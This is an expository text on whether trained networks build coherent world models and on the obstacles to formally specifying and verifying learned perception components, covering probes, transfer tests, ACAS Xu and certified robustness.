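In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so working out the position from a list of moves takes some calculation.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next move in records of Othello games. They gave it no rules and no picture of the board, only a list of symbols, one for each square played, with no indication of which squares are neighbours. They trained one version on championship games from a collection of about 140,000 and another on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves.

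In unseen games, the network's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time for the synthetic version, 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorization cannot explain this, because a network trained without any games that began with one particular move of the four possible openings still had an error rate of only 0.02% on ordinary test games.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong. Probes with one hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong on the synthetic version, against about 25% on an untrained network. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers adjusted its activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then let the network finish its calculation. This allowed them to control its choice of moves, which is good evidence that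 the representation is causal.

The linear probes had failed because they tested whether each disc was black or white. Neel Nanda and colleagues showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that the network instead records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe can read the board in those terms, and simple vector arithmetic on the activations is enough to control the network's moves. So when a probe finds nothing, the network may still have a model in terms that nobody has thought of.

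The computer scientist Andrew Ng cited the result from this small Othello network as support for the view that language models build world models and, with qualifications, understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the network uses a representation of the board, and that someone may call this understanding within Othello. But a system can reason well with a model it has acquired and still have no way to acquire another.

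### Good directions from an incoherent map

A network can appear to track its location without having a coherent map. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with taxi journeys in Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained one transformer on the shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides, another on the routes that were shortest after they randomly changed street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks through the streets.

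Between 96% and 99% of the transformers' routes were valid, and 97% of those from the first transformer were the shortest possible. A linear probe on the activations could usually identify which intersection a journey had reached.

But checking one turn at a time is a weak test. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep, until all are full. A program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move from more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. Longer continuations are a better test. Two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same continuations, and routes that reach different places should differ in at least some. The table gives scores for both tests, along with results for the two Othello networks that Li and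 colleagues trained.

| Network's training data | Top choice is legal | Probe reads the state correctly | Treats equal states alike | Tells different states apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | About 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, routes with traffic | About 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Taxi, random walks | About 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 94.8% | 90.6% of squares | 0.00 | 0.27 |
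| Othello, synthetic games | 99.99% | 98.3% of squares | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The test for equal states is strict. The researchers sampled up to 30 continuations for each pair of routes, and a pair failed if the network accepted even one of them after one route but rejected it after the other. A score of 0.50 therefore does not mean that half the map is wrong. When they compared only the next turn, the random-walk network scored 100%.

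Other evidence suggests that the errors are more than random mistakes. Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, adding a false street only when a route made no sense without it. The map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they put random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

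Detours made some of the networks much less reliable. When the researchers replaced 1% of the shortest-route network's turns with other legal ones, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and at 10% it fell to 8%. The random-walk network still completed 74% of its routes with three-quarters of its turns replaced. The Othello networks differed in the same way. When the researchers substituted random legal moves 10% of the time, the network trained on synthetic games still produced a legal game in 97% of cases, and the one trained on championship games did so in 5%.

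*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that a model recovers the structure of the world only as far as its training data require. Shortest routes never show what to do after a wrong turn, and champions avoid most of the positions that random play reaches. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't separate it from the effect of dataset size. The random datasets were also far larger, with 91 million walks against 2.9 million shortest routes, and 20 million synthetic games against 140,000 champion games.

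According to the same book, large language models mostly track states without having a coherent model, since people write only about the parts of the world they find worth describing. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the seating completely, but scored only 0.21 on a measure of whether it treated equivalent sets of clues alike. Newer models may do better, but correct answers alone would not show that they do.

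### Planetary orbits

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet, F = G·m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also covers problems that Kepler's ellipses do not, such as the fall of an apple.

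In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn Newtonian mechanics. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions for unseen systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

The researchers then tested transfer by briefly training the network to predict the force on each planet, supplying the true force for 1% of the positions in our own solar system. Its predictions were poor, although a network that had already learned Newtonian mechanics would need few examples. They next trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula, to summarise its predictions. Each of five samples of systems gave a different formula,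 none of them close to Newton's. The best formula for one sample was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)). The same search recovered the correct law every time from the predictions of a comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the first team had encoded positions. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate symbols, so the network had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring places, and it learned this badly. In its internal representation, a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds. A network that cannot measure distance is unlikely to find a law that depends on it.

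Liu and colleagues entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. Transformers then predicted simpler orbits accurately, but what they learned depended on how many past positions they could use. With the last 100 positions, a linear probe could recover the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two, the probe recovered the force better than the dimensions, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force. Two positions are enough for Newton's method, because the force and the current motion determine what happens next.

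The network that learned the ellipses predicted better than the one that learned the force, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training rewards accurate prediction, so it did not favour Newton's law. The planets in the first team's simulation also did not affect one another, so ellipses were enough to describe every orbit in the data. This result is close to Chomsky's complaint about statistical models of language, but it also suggests a remedy. Liu and colleagues got the law by building in one general assumption, that the future depends only on the immediate past. They knew to do this because they already knew the law, and nobody knows an equivalent assumption for street scenes.

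Vafa and colleagues applied a similar transfer test to Othello. They labelled every possible board 0 or 1 at random, trained networks on a few labelled games, and tested whether the networks gave the same label to different games that reached the same board. A transformer that had already learned to predict Othello moves did no better than one starting from random parameters. They also trained another type of network to reconstruct the board. It often produced the wrong board, but one that allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board, so it had recovered little more than it needed for its original task of predicting moves.

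### Weather and the missing hurricanes

A conventional weather forecasting program approximately solves the known equations by dividing the atmosphere into cells and calculating how air, heat and moisture move between them. A learned forecaster contains none of these equations. It learns from a record of past weather to predict the atmosphere a few hours ahead, and repeating this step extends the forecast to days. The record is typically several decades of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

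Learned weather models now match or beat physical ones on most standard measures. Lam and colleagues reported in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (2023) that DeepMind's GraphCast was more accurate than ECMWF's main physical model on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one machine. In 2024 a successor, GenCast, which forecasts a range of possible outcomes, beat ECMWF's equivalent system on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. ECMWF has run a learned model of its own alongside its physical one since February 2025, and the American weather service introduced a version of GraphCast in December 2025. These systems still depend indirectly on physics, because a physical model helped produce their training data and usually helps produce the description of current weather from which a forecast starts.

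Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam tested whether Pangu-Weather, Huawei's deep-learning weather model, had learned how the atmosphere works. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2024), they introduced artificial disturbances, such as a patch of heating in the tropics, and the model responded much as the real atmosphere would. But Tobias Selz and George Craig had found in 2023 that very small disturbances grew more slowly in Pangu-Weather than physics requires. Someone relying on the model would conclude that weather is predictable much further ahead than it is.

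Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test of transfer in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, published in *PNAS*. They trained copies of FourCastNet, a machine-learning weather model, on data from 1979 to 2015. One copy was trained on all the data, and another on the data without any periods that had a tropical cyclone of Category 3, 4 or 5, the strongest on the scale. The two were about equally accurate on ordinary global weather. The researchers then tested both on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The copy trained without strong storms consistently forecast these as much weaker than they were.

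Other copies were trained with strong storms removed from only one ocean, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. They had some success forecasting Category 5 storms in that ocean, so FourCastNet could apply what it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. It could not extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones. The equations of a physical model apply to storms of any strength, although a coarse grid can make the model underestimate the strongest ones.

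FourCastNet is one of the older learned forecasters. Sun and colleagues did not test newer ones, which learn in similar ways, but they expect the result to hold for them too. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, a 2025 comparison by Zhang and colleagues, supports this expectation. It found that ECMWF's physical model beat GraphCast and two other learned forecasters on record-breaking heat, cold and wind, although the learned ones were often better on average. A PAC guarantee would not rule out poor forecasts of record-breaking events, because it bounds only the average error.

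### Altered binding sites

AlphaFold 3 and similar programs, known as co-folding models, predict how a protein and a small molecule such as a drug fit together. Chemists understand the main forces involved. For example, a charged part of the molecule sits near an opposite charge on the protein, and two atoms cannot occupy the same space. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), Masters, Mahmoud and Lill tested whether the predictions of four of these programs follow such principles.

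One test used an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. All four programs put the ATP in the enzyme's binding pocket. The researchers then changed the enzyme's sequence so that every amino acid in contact with the ATP became glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed most of what had held the ATP in place. The programs still put the ATP in the same position. Next, the researchers replaced the same amino acids with phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the pocket. The predictions changed more but remained biased towards the original site, sometimes with atoms overlapping.

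This suggests that the programs had partly learned which proteins go with ATP instead of what makes ATP bind. However, nobody made the altered enzymes in a laboratory to confirm that ATP no longer binds to them. The programs also have to place ATP somewhere, even if it would really drift away, so its position alone is weak evidence of a mistake. Overlapping atoms are stronger evidence, because no real structure has them.

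### A theorem about general agents

The experiments so far concern predictors, which take no actions. An agent pursuing many different goals might need a better model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain assumptions, such an agent must have a world model, which they define as an estimate, for every state and action, of the probability of each possible next state. This differs from state tracking because it concerns the effects of actions.

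The assumptions are that the environment has a finite number of states, that every state is reachable from every other, that the probabilities of moving between states never change, and that the agent can always observe the complete state. The agent is given goals made up of steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between two such sequences. For every goal of up to n steps, if the best possible agent would succeed with probability p, this agent must succeed with probability at least (1 − δ)·p.

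Someone who can give such an agent goals and watch its actions can work out P without looking inside it. Suppose the question is how often pressing a certain button in a certain room opens a door. The questioner offers the agent a choice of two goals over 100 presses: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. With r = 0, a competent agent aims for "more than r". As r increases, the agent eventually switches to "at most r", and the switch comes near the typical number of openings. If it switches at r = 30, the probability is about 0.3. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives a complete model of the environment. The error in each estimate P̂ is at most

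|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an agent that can handle goals of up to 201 steps and succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent (δ = 0.5), the error for an outcome with probability 0.5 is at most √(0.5/100), or about 0.07. Reducing this bound to 0.01 would require goals of about 10,000 steps. For an outcome with probability 0.001, the bound is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself, so the agent may have learned nothing about that outcome. Richens and colleagues accept that an imperfect agent need not learn rare transitions, but some of those transitions may be the accidents that a safety case has to cover.

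A simplified version of the method recovered a model from an agent in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The model became more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer goals, even though the agent violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals.

A second theorem covers agents that optimise only the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent can be perfect at its task even though nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its behaviour. The first theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a world model in a system that plans only one step ahead. It also does not apply to a pedestrian detector, which pursues no goals.

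The assumption of full observation excludes most domains that lack formal models. A driver cannot see a child behind a parked van or read another driver's intentions. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about such hidden variables. Streets also change, so the probabilities are not fixed.

The extraction procedure also requires a list of the environment's states before it starts, because the questioner has to state goals in terms of them. A 20-state test environment comes with this list. In a domain without exact definitions, such as street traffic, nobody has a complete list of situations, and a goal that mentions "a pedestrian about to cross" leaves open which situations count. The procedure can supply missing probabilities only after someone has defined the states.

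The theorem also establishes less than the paper's title may suggest. It shows that the agent's behaviour contains the information, but Richens and colleagues caution that it does not show whether the agent uses the information to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would meet the theorem's conditions, although Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would probably not call it a model.

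### Getting a model out

Some proposals for proving AI systems safe would start from a learned world model, and the proof would require a model that people or programs can read. For simple tasks, researchers can already turn a trained network into ordinary code. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) train a small recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time and keeps an internal state. An automatic procedure simplifies the network and looks for a way to write its state as a few whole numbers or bits. It then lists the next state and output for each state and input, and searches for a short formula that reproduces the list.

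Adding two binary numbers shows why this can work. Someone adding column by column has to remember only whether to carry a 1, so the network's internal state can reduce to a single bit. The resulting table has eight rows (two carry values times four pairs of input digits), and a short formula covers all of them. The method produced correct Python programs for 32 of 62 such tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 failed when asked to write the code directly. Current language models would probably do better than GPT-4, but the method does not depend on existing programs written by people. Once the program is extracted, one can discard the network and prove the program correct without analyzing the network's parameters.

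The tasks in that study have exact definitions and short solutions, but physicists have had some success with richer data. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2023), Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on the movements of the solar system, though they had built Newton's laws of motion into its design. Liu and colleagues found the force inside their network because they knew to probe for it, and they consider extracting clean laws automatically from a general-purpose network an open problem.

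In a draft titled *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) argues that nobody will ever have a usable theory of a large network. He compares a network to a multiplication program that looks up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. The only theory of that program is the table itself, so however many answers someone checks, the next one may be wrong. He argues that the only theory of a network is likewise its list of billions of parameters, and that any world model used for safety should be conventional software.

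This is not true of all networks. The Othello network also has millions of parameters, but the short statement "it keeps track of whose disc is on each square" correctly predicts how it will respond to changes. Researchers have to investigate case by case whether a large network has a short description, and some networks may not have one that people could use. Even with the compression method of Qiu and colleagues, the description of a billion-parameter model is about a billion bits long.

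The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda that followed a 2025 conference, gives a version of Polanyi's paradox in which a physicist can write a program to steer a rocket but not one to recognise their own mother. Steering follows from a few equations, but recognising a face may depend on thousands of small cues that cannot be summarised more briefly. A program extracted from a face-recognition network might be almost as long as the network and no easier to check.

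A system can also keep part of its model outside the network. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that an agent can maintain and consult a map, a file of notes or a program that simulates its environment. People can inspect these directly, without probes. A car with an explicit map of Manhattan would not plan routes over flyovers that don't exist, but it would still need a network to detect pedestrians.

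## Why recognition and language tasks resist formal specification

A car with an explicit street map still needs a network to detect pedestrians. A proof about that network needs a specification Φ, which states exactly what the network should output for each image. The second premise of the argument against provable safety is that nobody can write Φ for the tasks where engineers use machine learning. This premise is strong for recognising pedestrians and much weaker for writing code. For many tasks in between, engineers can write part of a specification.

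### A logical definition of "pedestrian"

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, start from a description that most people would accept: a pedestrian has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected, and is standing. They translate this into first-order logic, a formal language in which ∧ means "and" and ∃ means "there exists":

Ped1(I) ≡ Object(I) ∧ ∃ l, l′, t, a, a′, h ∈ I · Leg(l) ∧ Leg(l′) ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Arm(a) ∧ Arm(a′) ∧ Head(h) ∧ Connected(l, l′, t, a, a′) ∧ l ≠ l′ ∧ a ≠ a′

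The last two conditions prevent one leg or one arm from counting twice. Salay and Czarnecki offer the formula only as a sufficient condition, meaning that anything satisfying it is very probably a pedestrian. It misses many pedestrians, such as someone in a wheelchair, someone with one arm, or someone whose head is behind a road sign. A mannequin in a shop window satisfies it. Another rule could exclude anything in a shop window, but "shop window" would need a definition too.

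The formula also does not match the description it came from. It does not require the object to be standing, and its list of connected parts leaves out the head, so a body with a detached head next to it would satisfy the formula.

Someone could extend the formula with clauses for wheelchairs, missing limbs and hidden heads, much as the English Resource Grammar grew from six patterns to 300 constructions, but the longer formula would still have what Salay and Czarnecki call a grounding problem. A camera produces an array of numbers, and the formula can be applied to that array only if "leg" is defined in terms of pixels. A leg may be bare, in trousers, under a long skirt or half hidden by a bag, so "leg" is as hard to define as "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki suggest describing bodies with a flexible wire frame instead of logical symbols. Programs have detected pedestrians this way, but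 they learn part of the description from examples.

Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) point out in *CAMUS* that formally specifying pedestrian detection is circular. The natural requirement is that a car detects every pedestrian in any image, whatever the weather or camera angle. Stating this formally requires an exact test for whether an image contains pedestrians and where they are, and such a test would already be a perfect pedestrian detector.

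Most software does not have this problem because its specification is much simpler than the program. A sorting program can be long and complicated, but its specification only requires the output to contain the same items as the input, in sorted order.

### What carmakers lose without a specification

Salay and Czarnecki estimated the practical effect using ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems in road vehicles. Its part on software lists 83 methods, including ways to verify a design and derive tests from requirements. Salay and Czarnecki judged which of the verification and testing methods engineers could still use for a component without a specification. They counted methods that the standard highly recommends twice as much as those it recommends, and averaged the scores over the standard's four levels of risk. About half the methods remained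 usable, with a score of 0.50 for verification and 0.52 for testing.

Those scores assume that people can interpret the component's implementation. When a specification exists but nobody can interpret the implementation, the scores were 0.26 for verification and 0.97 for testing. A neural network that detects pedestrians lacks both a specification and an interpretable implementation. Salay and Czarnecki did not score that combination, but its scores cannot exceed 0.26 and 0.52, because any method that works without both also works when only one is missing. The scores count methods and do not measure how much safety is lost. Some of the remaining methods may be the more useful ones. For example, reviewers can read through the logic of an interpretable detector without a written specification, because people are experts at recognising pedestrians.

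Salay and Czarnecki also propose a rule that would make the second premise true. Engineers could use machine learning for a safety requirement only after checking that ordinary programming could not do the job acceptably. A requirement that someone can specify completely would normally go to a programmer, so most of the learned components in a car built under this rule would lack a complete specification.

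### Why a training set is not a specification

Machine-learning engineers often use labelled data in place of a specification. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes a formal design specification as generally infeasible for learned models, and careful choice of training data as the common substitute.

A training set determines the right answer only for the examples in it. Suppose two pedestrian detectors agree with every label in a set of a million photographs but disagree about a new photograph of a wheelchair user at dusk. The labels give no basis for calling either detector wrong. Safety engineers want a specification because it covers every case of a given kind, including cases nobody has photographed.

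Good results on the training set are not verification either, because training fitted the parameters to those examples. Salay and Czarnecki add that dangerous situations are often rare and may hardly appear in the data.

Engineers can write requirements for the data set. Salay and Czarnecki want it to cover the whole range of inputs, with more examples of the riskier ones. A carmaker might require 5,000 night-time photographs of wheelchair users, and an auditor could count them. But a network trained on a data set that meets this requirement could still fail to detect a wheelchair user who isn't in the photographs.

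### Partial specifications

A partial specification rules out some wrong answers without determining the right one. Salay and Czarnecki give the example that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall. This is a necessary condition, so it can show that something is not a pedestrian but not that it is one. A car that measures heights with another sensor could use this condition to reject some of the network's mistakes. The condition is only very probably true, since a street performer on stilts could violate it.

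Another kind of partial specification is an invariance, a change to the input that should leave the answer the same. If g is the change and F the detector, the requirement is

F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I

Salay and Czarnecki give examples of image changes that should not affect a pedestrian detector's answer, such as shifting the contents one pixel to the right, adding snow or changing the light. These requirements can be written without defining a pedestrian, but they are difficult to state correctly. Suppose each shift fills the empty column on the left with black. Enough shifts turn any image completely black, and the answer must stay the same after each one, so only a detector that gives the same answer for every image meets the requirement. The intended requirement applies only while the pedestrian stays in the frame, and stating that condition takes a definition of "pedestrian".

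Engineers can also base a requirement on human performance. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) measures how much a photograph can be blurred or otherwise distorted before people stop recognising the object in it. The network's answers must then remain reliable over the same range. This sets a defensible limit on the distortion without defining the object, but it covers only the distortions that somebody thought to test.

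In specification mining, an algorithm looks for rules that fit a collection of examples. It might find that everything labelled "pedestrian" in a data set is between 0.5 and 2.1 metres tall and touches the ground. People can read and correct such rules, which is an advantage over raw labels, but the rules can be wrong about cases missing from the data. The pedestrian rule would exclude a child on a parent's shoulders if the data set had no such child.

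### Requirements for the whole car

Often the most useful step is to specify what a car should do and leave recognition undefined. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont et al., 2019) presents a toolkit that takes this approach. In one simulated test, a car had to steer around a broken-down vehicle and some traffic cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car began to change lanes when the estimate fell below 15 metres. The specification was a formula that required the car to keep a minimum distance from the cones and not to overshoot while changing lanes. It did not have to define a traffic cone in pixels, because the simulator recorded where the cones were.

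The toolkit searched for small changes to the scene that would make the car break the rule. It could move or turn objects, repaint the broken-down vehicle, and alter the car's speed and reaction time. It found that the network failed to detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange. The car then changed lanes too late and hit the vehicle. The search could not have proved that no failures existed, because it tried only a sample of scenes.

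A requirement for the whole car can also yield requirements for its parts. In the emergency-braking example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second had to start braking 27 metres from a stationary object. If detection and the brakes together take half a second to respond, the car covers another 10 metres, so the network must detect the object from at least 37 metres away. This requirement can be stated using distances and times, without mentioning arms and legs. But a proof that the network meets it would still need the description of camera images that E lacks.

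A stricter requirement is sometimes easier to write. Salay and Czarnecki argue that engineers could specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" precisely and implement it with ordinary code and suitable sensors. A car that avoids every obstacle also avoids every pedestrian. But the car may still need to know which obstacles are people, because people move less predictably than objects and because, in an extreme case, the car may be unable to avoid hitting one of two obstacles.

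### ACAS Xu, a network with meaningful inputs

Researchers have proved that some neural networks satisfy statements about real hazards. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers started with a mathematical model of how two aircraft move and calculated the best advice for each situation. The resulting table took up more than two gigabytes, too much for some aircraft computers, so researchers trained neural networks to approximate it in less than three megabytes.

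*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 45 networks, which serve as a standard test for verification programs. Each has 300 neurons (units that add up weighted inputs) in six layers. The five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

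Because the inputs have meanings, people can write conditions that pilots would understand. One of the ten standard properties covers an aircraft that is almost straight ahead and flying towards the drone:

- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- the direction is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead
- the relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, or nearly opposite
- the drone flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the other aircraft at 960 or more

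For every combination of inputs in these ranges, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues built Reluplex, a program to check such properties. Each hidden neuron in ACAS Xu is a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs its weighted sum if that is positive (active) and zero otherwise (inactive). With 300 neurons there are up to 2^300 combinations of active and inactive neurons, far too many to check separately. Within any one combination, however, the network is a set of linear equations. Reluplex splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases only when it cannot complete the check otherwise. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 checks.

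Girard-Satabin and colleagues note that ACAS Xu does not face the problem of perception, because sensors and radio messages supply the other aircraft's position. A camera-based system would first have to find the aircraft in an image. ACAS Xu is also an exception to the second premise, since its designers had a formal model and used learning only to save memory.

### Local robustness

The inputs of an image classifier are pixel values, and specifying ranges for individual pixels is almost useless for describing pedestrians. Researchers have instead concentrated on a failure they can define exactly. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a change too small for people to notice can make a network misclassify an image. Such altered images are called adversarial examples. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues changed each pixel of a photograph of a panda by less than 1% of the brightness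 range, and a network classified the result as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

Local robustness is the absence of adversarial examples near a particular image. Let x₀ be the image and ε the largest permitted change to any of its values. The permitted images form a norm ball:

B(x₀, ε) = { x : |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i }

The network C is locally robust at x₀ if C(x) = C(x₀) for every x in this ball. Other versions of the definition limit the total change instead of the change to each value. Brightness usually runs from 0 to 255, so researchers write ε as a fraction such as 2/255. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each can go up or down by up to two levels, the ball contains about 10^2147 images, which is too many to test one by one, though a proof can cover them all.

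Researchers have to choose which images a network should be robust around, because no useful network could be robust around all of them. A long series of tiny changes can turn any photograph into any other. If none of those changes affected the answer, the network would give the same answer to every image.

### Bound propagation by hand

Most leading verification programs rely on bound propagation, which follows a range of possible values through the network layer by layer. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden ReLU neurons:

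h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

The output is y = h₁ − h₂, and a positive y means "pedestrian". For the image x₀ = (0.6, 0.4), h₁ is 1.0 and h₂ is 0.2, so y is 0.8. The table gives the ranges when each input can change by 0.1 or 0.3.

| Quantity | Range for ε = 0.1 | Range for ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| x₂ | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| h₁ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
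| h₂ | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.8 |
| y | 0.4 to 1.2 | −0.4 to 1.6 |

The lowest y in each case is the smallest h₁ minus the largest h₂. For ε = 0.1 this is 0.4, which proves that every image in the ball gets the answer "pedestrian".

For ε = 0.3 the lower bound is negative, so the proof fails, but an adversarial example may not exist. The bound combines the smallest h₁, which needs x₁ = 0.3, with the largest h₂, which needs x₁ = 0.9, and x₁ cannot have both values. Better methods track how the neurons depend on the inputs, and split the problem into cases when a neuron could be active or inactive. If h₂ is active, then y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.2. If h₂ is inactive, then y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.4. The output is positive in both cases, so the network is robust for ε = 0.3.

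Every neuron that needs splitting can double the number of cases, and this is the main reason why large networks are difficult to verify.

### Certified accuracy

The usual measure of success is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved local robustness. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained to be easy to certify. The test images come from CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, which has slightly larger photographs of 200 kinds of object. The verifier had 1,000 seconds per image.

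| Images and radius | Network | Correct | Correct and certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
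| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The wide network on the second row may be more robust than the one above it, because its true share would be 74.6% if every undecided image were robust. Training for certification also greatly reduces ordinary accuracy. Networks trained without that aim classify more than 99% of CIFAR-10 correctly, while those in the table trained for a radius of 8/255 classify less than 60% correctly, even when the images haven't been altered by an attack.

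A second approach designs the network so that there is a fixed limit, called a Lipschitz bound, on how fast its output can change as the input changes. If the winning class leads by a large enough margin, the network is certifiably robust at that image, and no search is needed. *LipNeXt* (2026), which scales such networks to a billion parameters, lists an earlier network of this kind with 71.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 49.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255. This radius limits the total change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), so an attacker could change one value by 108 levels or all 3,072 by just under two. The radius is therefore not directly comparable with those in the table.

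Many more networks resist known attacks than have been proved to resist all attacks. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of Lipschitz-bounded networks, reports that the best accuracy against actual attacks on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 is 74%, from a network trained on 300 million generated images. The best certified figure in the table at that radius is 35.49%. Some of the difference comes from the limits of verification and certified training, but some images may be vulnerable to attacks that haven't been tried. More data helps slowly; in one measurement the review cites, doubling the training set added about five percentage points of certified accuracy.

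Verification programs are improving, and more people are building them. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 13 programs and 30 sets of problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with case-splitting. Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code. The largest network has 138 million parameters, but the two vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 each. Their designers made them shallow and narrow so that verification programs could handle them, and the transformers classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

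### Distance in pixels and difference in meaning

Local robustness is a proxy for the requirement people care about, that the answer should change only when the meaning of the image does. Distance in pixels is a poor measure of meaning, because images that are close in pixels can differ in meaning and images that are far apart can have the same meaning.

Images that are close in pixels can differ in meaning. Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat has a brightness of 20 out of 255 and the road behind has a brightness of 14. Replacing the pedestrian's pixels with road changes each value by only six levels, so the image of the empty road lies within 8/255 of the original photograph. A network certified at that radius around the original must give both images the same answer, so it is wrong about one of them. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson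 et al., 2024) describes a similar problem in a small study where people viewed the altered photographs that had fooled the paper's best network. The study estimated that human accuracy under such attacks also levels off near 90%, because some of the altered images no longer match their original labels.

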